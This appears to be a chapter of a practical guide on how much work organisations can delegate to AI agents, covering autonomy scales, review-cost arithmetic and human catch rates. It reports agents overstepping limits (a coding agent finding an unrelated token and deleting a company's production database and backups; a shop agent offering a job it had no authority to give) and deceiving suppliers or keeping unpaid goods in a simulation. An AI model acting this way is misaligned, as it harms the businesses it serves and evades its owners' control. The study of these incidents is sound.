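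Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that score-driven training works best where software can check the result, and nobody can quickly check whether a new line of research was a good choice.

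Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their own project, which gives agents long and loosely defined work, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that models can be worse at open-ended tasks and still be improving at them. He finds rapid progress almost everywhere and puts the harder-to-check tasks only a couple of years behind. He also argues that checkability is a matter of degree, and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. The two views conflict less than they seem to, since the gap can widen while models improve at both kinds of work. The larger disagreement is about how soon the gap will close.

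For now, the gap affects how an organisation should read test results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmarks with figures from real work inside two AI companies. At a success rate of 80 percent, the projected task length was 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw. Even with a refund, software can check whether the agent counted the days since delivery correctly, but not so easily whether it should have believed the customer.

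### Not knowing the workplace

A model can't take into account a phone call it was never told about, however good its judgment. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a book-trading experiment in which the agents traded well, but the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they served. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a short chat what they liked to read, and agents then traded the books for them. As a test, each employee and their agent ranked the same ten books. Their rankings agreed on 61 percent of pairs, where guessing would get about 50.

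Running a shop requires much more of this background, and somebody has to keep it up to date. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people did the physical work. It found suppliers competently but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

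Claudius also did not stick to corrections. An employee questioned the point of a 25 percent staff discount when staff were 99 percent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so Claudius had to rely on notes. Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on missing tools and instructions, and suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too ready to grant requests.

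Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that tested that diagnosis. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had a customer database, could always see what it had paid for each item, and was instructed to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but the company counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. That agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

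By September 2026 models had become much better at the commercial side, at least in simulation. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, gives each model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. But the three newest models all deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it hadn't paid for. A shop owner who saw only the balance wouldn't know this. Real shops still seem harder to run. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed that same month to a report of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

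### Not noticing the limits of competence or permission

Several of the second-phase failures had little to do with prices. An employee proposed agreeing a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one employee's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that another employee had been elected chief executive. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* later talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock.

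A new shop assistant might not know about onion contracts either, but would probably ask somebody before signing one. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) found that agents running on Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5 did not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence or when they should defer to their owner. The paper distinguishes getting stuck and waiting, which is easy, from noticing the limit in advance and handing the task over.

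PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its case shows what can happen when an agent doesn't hand over. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. Crane, the company's founder, tells the story in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the data, gave its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

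The trouble began when the agent hit a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected. A careful employee would have tried to find out which key was wrong, or asked Crane. Instead, the agent set out to delete a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It had written rules, and the one it later quoted banned destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user requested them. That rule doesn't mention databases, but an employee would have understood that it covered them too.

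The agent needed an access token, which works like a password for software, to delete the volume. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. An employee who found such a token would normally ask whose it was and what it was for. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it also allowed deletions across the whole account. He complains that all of Railway's tokens had such powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

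The agent then sent the delete command. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that the volume had the same name in staging and in production, the live system that customers use. That could have misled a person too, though a careful one would have checked which volume they were about to erase. Railway's control panel held deletions for 48 hours so users could reverse them, but a command sent directly by software took effect at once, without confirmation.

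The deletion took nine seconds and erased the backups too, because Railway kept them with the volume. A careful engineer would have confirmed that a separate copy existed before touching the original, and PocketOS could have kept a recent one elsewhere. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings while drivers arrived to collect cars. Railway also kept emergency backups at another site and later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* confirms that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by software.

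When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since a model can generate a plausible account of any mistake afterwards. It does suggest that the agent had the relevant rules available and that they didn't prevent the deletion. Similar accidents have continued. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server.

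### Lack of understanding or lack of context

Language models may lack some basic understanding of the world that no amount of instruction will supply, or they may mostly lack context, which better instructions, tools and training can provide. There is a good deal of evidence for the second explanation. Claudius stopped losing money after Anthropic gave it records, procedures and better models. Wu and colleagues recovered much of the missing common sense by rewording the question, and found that simple changes to the instructions substantially improved scores. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* grew out of a chance discovery that an interview coaching product answered "drive", although every model its makers tried on its own answered "walk".

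But instructions that work in a test may not work in a company. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a short set of reasoning instructions on the car-wash question. With these instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When the same text was placed inside two longer sets of instructions, of the kind that commercial products use, the model answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one and 6 times out of 20 with the other. A company's instructions tend to grow in this way, as people add a line after every mistake.

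Li and colleagues found that one instruction lifted GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions where a hidden condition applied, but didn't make the model any better at telling those questions from ones where no condition applied. Only one of the twelve such comparisons they had planned in advance showed a real improvement. Every request in the test by Wu and colleagues contains a trap, so an instruction that made a model suspicious of everything would raise its score there too. The test can't rule out that this happened.

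Neither explanation fits all the evidence. The rise from 41.7 to 81.9 percent on SimpleBench makes a permanent barrier seem unlikely, at least for short questions. But Claude Opus 4.6, which answered the car-wash question correctly all ten times in Wunderlich's test, also deleted PocketOS's database even though its instructions contained the rules. Missing context probably accounts for more of the failures at work than missing understanding. New employees also lack context, but they usually get by because they ask. The shop can write down the café's discount once it knows the agent needs it, but until agents ask more reliably, the shop will often learn what it should have written down when a customer complains.

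## How to decide how much a model may do

Agents do not yet reliably stop and ask when they should, so an organisation has to decide beforehand what a model may do alone and what a person must see first. Engineers had to make the same decision about earlier machines, and they started by drawing up scales of how much a machine does on its own.

### Scales of autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. The scale has ten levels. In the wording usually quoted, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within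 a limited time. At level 7 it acts and always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if someone asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. If the kitchen goods shop lets its agent issue refunds and send the clerk a list of them, it is at level 7. If the list goes to a folder that nobody opens, the shop is closer to level 8.

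A system may gather information alone but leave the decision to a person, so a single number can't describe its level of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The refund agent might look up orders and compare dates with the policy on its own, suggest a decision for the clerk to accept, and leave the payment to the clerk. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, because automation changes their work as well as replacing part of it, and second by the machine's reliability and the harm its decisions could cause.

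*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles for the user, based on what is left for that person to do: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In its example, an employee wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The model, its tools and the request stay the same across all five roles to show how the roles differ.

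As an operator, the employee does most of the work. They decide to read existing studies first and then analyse some data, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a study on request and completes lines of code. As a collaborator, the employee shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the employee edits it, gives the agent the reading and keeps the data analysis. Both add their findings to a shared document, and the employee can take over the agent's part if it starts citing papers that don't exist.

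An employee acting as a consultant gives the agent directions but may be unable to take over its work. The agent plans and carries out the research, asking along the way which topics deserve more depth and whether its references look sound. The employee can comment, pause the agent or ask it to redo a step. An approver hears from the agent much less often. The employee in this role lists in advance which actions need permission, and otherwise the agent contacts them only when it is stuck, for example when a database needs a password. Before writing up its findings, the agent asks an approver to accept a bullet-pointed report, whereas it might ask a consultant what sort of report they want. An observer receives the finished report. They can read a log of the agent's work and switch the agent off in an emergency, but they can't redirect it.

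Several rival scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with one by Morris and colleagues (2023), which names each level after the machine's role. "Consultant" means the AI at level 2 of Morris's scale, but the person at level 3 of Feng's. Companies also differ in what they mean by "human in the loop". IMA India interviewed senior leaders at ten organisations in India and found that some firms use the term when a person reviews every output, and others when a person is nominally available but rarely involved. A company that writes "consultant" or "human in the loop" into a policy should add a sentence on what the person does.

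### Ability, permission and reach

A model's ability limits how much an organisation can sensibly let it do, but the organisation still has to choose how much to allow within that limit. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, since a very capable agent can consult its user before every action and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, narrow task. Scores on ability tests therefore don't show how autonomously an agent works. Feng and colleagues suggest testing this with a helper on standby. The agent first attempts the tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the helper gives increasing help, starting with approvals and then advice, until the agent reaches that rate. The test measures the least help the agent needs on those tasks.

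How much the organisation should permit is a further question, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, give it a scale of its own. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and they compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval for it. They grade capability from C1, a model that only returns results when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Permission runs from A1 to A5:

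| Level | Nickname | What the agent may do | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Hands on | One bounded task at a time, when called | Run the work and correct mistakes directly |
| A2 | Instructions on | Advise | Decide and act |
| A3 | Eyes on | Carry out a series of steps that people approve or can reverse, or that have other safeguards | Supervise |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits, handle exceptions |
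| A5 | Mind off | Run operations within a policy | Write the policy |

Reviewers first assess the model's capability, which sets the highest level they can consider, and then look for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the application needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most real uses to stay between A1 and A3. They point out that at A4 a failure is more likely to come from a badly specified goal than from a mistake in carrying it out, so people have to think carefully before the agent starts. They leave evaluating the scheme across many applications to future work, so the procedure is reasonable, but there are no results yet to show that it prevents accidents.

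Permission still combines how far an agent's actions reach with how closely people watch it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates the two, much as IMDA's framework does. It adapts the five user roles to describe supervision and adds five levels of its own for reach, which it calls agency. From lowest to highest, the agent works only with text that someone gives it, uses safe local tools, reads outside sources, makes changes that are easy to undo, or makes changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

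An agent with little reach can work with little supervision. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that continuously scans new legislation and posts summaries to an internal page. It can't alter any official record, so a supervisor need only monitor it. An agent that sends formal notices has a long reach, but may be acceptable if an official triggers each notice. Safin and Balta consider the combination of long reach and light supervision the most valuable, but currently the hardest to deploy because of invented content, technical limits and the law. Their curves showing this trade-off are sketches that aren't based on measurements.

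### What to ask about the task

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven features of a task that affect how to delegate it: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background and sensitive information it needs) and subjectivity. Few managers will score every task on all eleven, and four of them matter most to the decision.

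Criticality is how much harm a failure would do. It can vary widely within one job. The shop's agent might describe a blue kettle as green in one message, and in the next tell a customer that a cracked kettle is safe to use.

Verifiability is how easily and reliably a result can be checked. Software can check a mathematical proof or test a piece of code, so it matters less who or what produced it, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or slow, expensive checking. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until each part has a suitable check. This works well for the totals in a monthly sales report, which a spreadsheet can recompute. But a recommendation in the same report to stop selling toasters, which may be the most important part, is hard to check however finely the work is divided.

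Reversibility is how fully the effects can be undone. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending the same text is not. An organisation can sometimes make an action easier to undo. Safin and Balta describe "write staging", in which the agent saves its change as a provisional record and the official record stays as it was until somebody confirms the change. Holding a refund until five o'clock before the money moves is a simple version. Staging helps only if someone might notice the mistake before the change takes effect.

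Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference rather than fact. Logos have no error rate, so no test can show that a model is 96 percent reliable at designing them. The person whose taste counts has to look at several versions and comment on them. This makes subjective work hard to hand over completely, but not dangerous, since the shop's owner can quickly reject a bad logo.

Two of ExxonMobil's systems show how these features can separate tasks that look alike. Both have one agent that passes requests to several specialised ones. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 but run it at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt data further along. It is allowed to act under supervision because people can compare its output with the true state of the data and reverse its repairs. The second helps engineers who review about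 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of A3 but only gives advice, at A2. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a crew can't undo the decision once they have installed equipment of the wrong size down a well.

### When a check is worth its cost

These features can be turned into a rough calculation. Let p be the probability that the model gets a piece of work wrong, and C the average cost of a mistake that nobody stops. Let r be the cost of having a person review one piece, and d the catch rate, the share of mistakes that the reviewer finds and stops. Then the average cost per piece is

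without review: pC

with review: r + p(1 − d)C

Review saves pdC and costs r, so it is worthwhile only if pdC is greater than r. Criticality and reversibility mainly affect C, while verifiability affects both r and d. The model's fee is the same with or without review, so the formula omits it.

Suppose the shop uses a model to write price quotations for cafés and hotels. The model gets 4 percent of quotations wrong (p), a wrong one costs £500 on average (C), and a review costs £6 of a clerk's time (r). These figures are invented. Without review, mistakes cost 0.04 × £500 = £20 per quotation. A clerk who catches half of them lowers the total to £6 + £10 = £16. A clerk who catches 13.6 percent raises it to £6 + £17.28 = £23.28, so the shop would do better without review. The two options cost the same when the share of mistakes the clerk catches (d) is r/(pC) = 6/20, or 30 percent.

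The shop could also have a person write each quotation alone. If that takes £15 of their time and they get 2 percent wrong, the total is £15 + £10 = £25. The ranking changes with the cost of a mistake:

| Average cost per quotation | Mistake costs £100 | Mistake costs £500 | Mistake costs £2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model, no review | £4.00 | £20.00 | £80.00 |
| Model, reviewer catches 50% | £8.00 | £16.00 | £46.00 |
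| Model, reviewer catches 13.6% | £9.46 | £23.28 | £75.12 |
| Person alone | £17.00 | £25.00 | £55.00 |

When a mistake costs £100, neither reviewer is worth paying. When it costs £2,000, even the weak reviewer saves money, but the person working alone is cheaper than the model with a weak reviewer. So adding a human check is not always the cautious choice. Whether it is depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate, d. Organisations usually know less about d than about the other figures, and measured catch rates vary widely.

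The shop also has to estimate p. If someone carefully checks 200 quotations and finds 8 wrong, the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 8 percent. A reviewer would have to catch 60 percent of mistakes to be worth £6 if the rate is 2 percent, but only 15 percent if it is 8 percent. A few hundred examples may be enough to decide whether a reviewer is worth the money, unless the expected benefit is close to the cost.

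Review can become wasteful as the model improves. If p falls to 1 percent and a mistake still costs £500, unreviewed mistakes cost an average of £5 per quotation, so even a perfect £6 review loses money. But the shop shouldn't assume that C and d have stayed the same, because the remaining mistakes may be the expensive ones or the ones a clerk is least likely to spot.

Reviewers can also add errors. Feng and colleagues note that when information is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. Suppose the clerk who catches half the mistakes also spoils 1 percent of the correct quotations, each costing the same £500. That adds 0.96 × 0.01 × £500 = £4.80 and raises the total from £16 to £20.80, slightly more than with no review.

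### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

So far the clerk has checked either everything or nothing. If the shop can tell which quotations are most likely to be wrong, it can send only those to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out when to do this in papers published in 1957 and 1970, while studying machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's rule, a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) should decline to identify a character whenever its probability of being wrong is greater than the loss from declining divided by the loss from a mistake. The exam penalties described earlier follow the same reasoning.

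If a clerk corrected every mistake in the quotations they saw, the shop's threshold would be £6/£500, or 1.2 percent. Real reviewers miss some mistakes, and the more they miss, the less a review is worth and the more doubtful a case should be before the shop pays for one. The threshold therefore rises to r/(dC), which is 2.4 percent if the catch rate d is 50 percent and about 8.8 percent if it is 13.6 percent.

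Suppose that four-fifths of the quotations are routine, with a 1 percent chance of a mistake, and the rest are unusual, with a 16 percent chance. The average is still 4 percent. If the better clerk reviews only the unusual ones, the average cost per quotation is £13.20, made up of £1.20 for reviews, £4 for mistakes in routine quotations and £8 for missed mistakes in unusual ones. That is less than the £16 for reviewing everything, and the clerk spends four-fifths less time on reviews.

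Safin and Balta describe a public body that moved to an arrangement like this. Its agent reads incoming emails, receipts and other documents, decides which department should deal with each one, and forwards it with a summary. In one version of the design, staff confirmed every item. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers sent only low-confidence items to staff. The task seems suited to this approach, since a department that receives the wrong receipt will probably notice and pass it on. Safin and Balta don't give the error rates or the threshold, so their account illustrates the method but doesn't show how much it saved.

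The weak point is the confidence figure. Lassiter and Bent list a suitable measure for checking it, called discrimination, which takes pairs of tasks, one that the agent got right and one that it got wrong, and counts how often the agent was more confident about the right one. If this happens about half the time, the agent's confidence is useless for choosing what to review. A model can also be confident about the mistakes that matter, as Claudius was about the onion contract. The shop could instead sort tasks by features it can observe directly, such as a new customer or an unusually large order, and measure how often the model errs in each group.

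### Where the average misleads

The calculation assumes that each piece of work is separate and that the organisation can absorb each loss. The first assumption often fails for agents because their work consists of many steps. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). To reach 99 percent overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time. A manager who sees almost no mistakes in individual steps could easily underestimate how often the whole task fails.

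This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that nothing corrects them. Agents sometimes notice a failed step and try again, which raises the success rate above 82 percent. An early mistake can also make later steps wrong, for instance if the agent picks the wrong customer and then does everything else correctly for that customer. In ExxonMobil's data system, Zheng and colleagues keep each specialised agent to three or four steps because models become less reliable over longer chains. At 99 percent a step, four steps would succeed 96 percent of the time. Checking the work between short chains is one of the few ways to gain this reliability without a better model.

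When copies of one model share the same mistakes, the worst month can be much worse even if the average loss is unchanged. At 1,000 quotations a month and a 4 percent error rate, the shop should expect about 40 wrong quotations and a loss of £20,000. If the errors are independent, the number will usually fall between 28 and 52. If instead the quotations are normally perfect, but in one month out of 25 a change in the supplier's price list makes every copy misread every price, the average loss is still £20,000 a month, but the shop loses £500,000 in a single month. The formula gives the same result in both cases, although a small shop might survive only the first.

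The average is the wrong guide for rare, ruinous losses, because a bankrupt business has no later years over which to average them out. Suppose each request the refund agent handles has a one in ten million chance of triggering an action that would cost £5 million and close the business. The expected loss is 50p per request, so by the formula, a £6 check isn't worth its cost. Yet an agent that handles 5,000 requests a day would have about a 17 percent chance of closing the business within a year.

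Nobody could measure such a probability beforehand either. To be 95 percent sure that it was below one in ten million, the shop would need about 30 million requests without an accident. A fixed limit is better. The shop can block the agent's access to the action, or require a second person to confirm it, regardless of the result of the calculation for ordinary cases. PocketOS's agent had no such limit when it found a token that could delete the company's database.

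C also depends on whose losses the organisation counts. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they use. In the banks, software approved or refused loans and staff had to explain the result to customers. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because workers remained accountable for the system's decisions. They add that the person who uses a system may not have chosen how much autonomy it has. The systems were not necessarily language models, and 16 interviews can't show how common the problem is. Still, a bank could count a wrong refusal as one lost loan and leave out the harm to the customer who couldn't buy a house and to the clerk who had to defend the decision without knowing the reason.

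### Why a time horizon is not a threshold

METR's time horizon, the figure about agents that a manager is most likely to have seen, is the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person that long, so the horizon is a poor limit on what to delegate. The agent may also finish much sooner than a person would. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* said that people often misinterpreted METR's original chart because its measures are complex.

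A success rate of 50 percent can be good enough. Suppose a programming job would take a person 27 hours at £40 an hour, or £1,080. An agent's attempt costs £100, including an automatic test that catches every failure. If each new attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, the company will need two attempts on average and pay £200. This is acceptable even though p is very high, because d is 100 percent and a failed attempt does no harm. The company should still limit the number of attempts, because if the job is beyond the agent, further attempts will fail too.

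A task well within the horizon can also be a bad one to hand over, because the horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how much harm a failure would do or whether anyone would notice it. A clerk decides a simple refund in a couple of minutes, yet a model that gets 1 percent of them wrong will make 50 mistakes a day if it handles 5,000 requests daily. The command that deleted PocketOS's database would have taken a person seconds to type.

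The trend is more useful to a manager than the level. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so an error rate the shop measured a year ago probably describes a model it no longer uses. The shop should measure the error rate again whenever it changes the model. A better model does not by itself reduce the cost of a wrong quotation.

### How much to delegate

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about how much autonomy to allow. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. In Safin and Balta's summary of their case, the risks to people rise with every increase in autonomy, and semi-autonomous systems with meaningful human oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Feng and colleagues partly agree, accepting that the risks of an agent that people only observe may outweigh the benefits in most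 cases. They make exceptions for agents in closed environments, such as simulations, and for work in which human involvement can be shown to make the result worse.

Rising risk alone doesn't prove the case, because the benefits of autonomy rise too. The argument is most convincing for agents that can affect a great deal, when a rare mistake could be ruinous and nobody could step in. It is much less convincing for a shop's agent that can only refund up to £20 to customers who have already paid. Nobody approves its individual decisions, but the payment software limits what they can cost.

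Others worry that organisations delegate too little. They can point out that if a model doesn't do the work, it usually falls to a person who also makes mistakes and costs more. In the invented example, the shop that refuses to use a model pays £25 for each quotation when it could pay £16. Safin and Balta warn that a very tightly constrained agent has almost no practical benefit. The harm from delegating too little is also harder to see than the harm from an accident, because it consists of slow replies and work that never gets done. IMA India reports that HSBC India has a person involved in all use of generative AI, although the bank fully automates some uses of older machine learning, such as fraud detection. By the formula, a bank with a rule like that will sometimes spend £6 to prevent £2 of expected loss. It may still prefer the rule, because one mistake can bring in a regulator and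 a simple rule is easier to enforce than hundreds of separate calculations.

Most of the firms that IMA India interviewed fall between these two positions. They give models more autonomy where an error would do less harm, and they also consider regulation, whether a person can check the output, and how reliable the system has proved. One logistics company runs more than 30 agents in its North American surface transport business, where the work is uniform and the company has decades of consistent data. People still do most of the work in its international freight forwarding, where rules and customs differ by region. One global bank puts each new use through a controlled trial, a pilot and a phased launch, and a committee can send it back at any stage. The bank does not deploy a system if an expert can't meaningfully judge its output.

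This is close to what the calculation recommends, and the gradual launch gives a firm time to measure p before much depends on it. But these are executives' descriptions of their own companies, without error rates, so they are better evidence of how firms explain their limits than of whether the limits are in the right place. Several firms also treat human review as the safe setting until they trust the model. One healthcare and consumer products company reviews everything "until everyone feels a little more confident". That confidence could grow simply because reviewers find no mistakes, which would happen if the model had stopped making them or if the reviewers had stopped noticing them. The oversight that Mitchell and colleagues want to keep has the same weakness, because it is meaningful only to the extent that the person in the loop catches errors.

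## How well people catch a model's errors

A clerk at a kitchen goods shop opens a model's quotation for forty kettles. The supplier raised its prices on Monday, but the model used the old list. To catch the mistake, the clerk must notice that the price needs checking, know or find the new price, and send the quotation back. The chance of catching it is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the clerk completed the ones before. If each chance is 80 percent, the clerk catches 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of such mistakes.

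### Where a review goes wrong

A model's confident errors are hard to notice because they look like its correct work. A quotation with an old price has the same layout and tone as a correct one. A clerk who has already approved two hundred quotations that were probably fine may have approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine requests for approval. Even an alert clerk may miss the error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the clerk may have the supplier's email about the price rise open on the same screen and still assume that the model took account of it.

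When the clerk does check, the model's figure can make the right one harder to find. People who see a number before making their own estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A clerk who would have priced the order at £1,400 from scratch may look at the model's £1,180, find it plausible and stop there. The clerk also needs a rough idea of what forty kettles cost. That knowledge fades if the model has written every quotation for a year, and a clerk who joined during that year may never have had it.

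Objecting takes time and sometimes courage. A clerk with an hourly target loses a few minutes by sending a quotation back, but if they approve a mistake, it may never be traced to them. A clerk who hasn't priced an order for months may notice a discrepancy and assume the model is right. Some reviewers have no power to object, like the bank staff who had to explain loan decisions made by software.

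### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running many of its commands. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over most of these approvals by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment comparing the check with people.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. A model that automatically classifies each action as safe or risky blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

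Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of the two blocked, and the rest follows by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring each command to get past both the automated check and a tester would have stopped 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, about 5 percent, when their overall rate would have given about 16. An organisation that puts a person behind an automated check should therefore measure how many of the check's misses the person catches, rather than assume that the person's usual catch rate still applies.

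The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The danger was visible in the text of the command and objecting took one click, so the experiment mostly tested whether people notice. It didn't cover work where the reviewer has to look something up. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and might have read more carefully if a mistake could have erased a month of their work. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make its product more attractive. Besides the catch rate, a buyer needs to know how often an automated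 check blocks safe commands, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100 percent of the dangerous ones.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent submits for approval. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a plan gives a person more to disagree with than a command does. Still, the gap suggests that people do engage when a request is rare and concerns something they care about. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent of users have also avoided some requests, either by switching off permission checks at some point or by clicking "don't ask again" for command-line instructions.

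Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences between them or their projects may explain part of the gap.

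### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Coders clicking through permission requests have little time or reason to study each one. Doctors making a diagnosis should catch more errors, and researchers have tested them by planting errors in the advice they were given.

The largest effect comes from an experiment that didn't use a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The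 most experienced rated 82.3 and 45.5 percent correctly. The review says that fluent, assured language could make generative models even more persuasive, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

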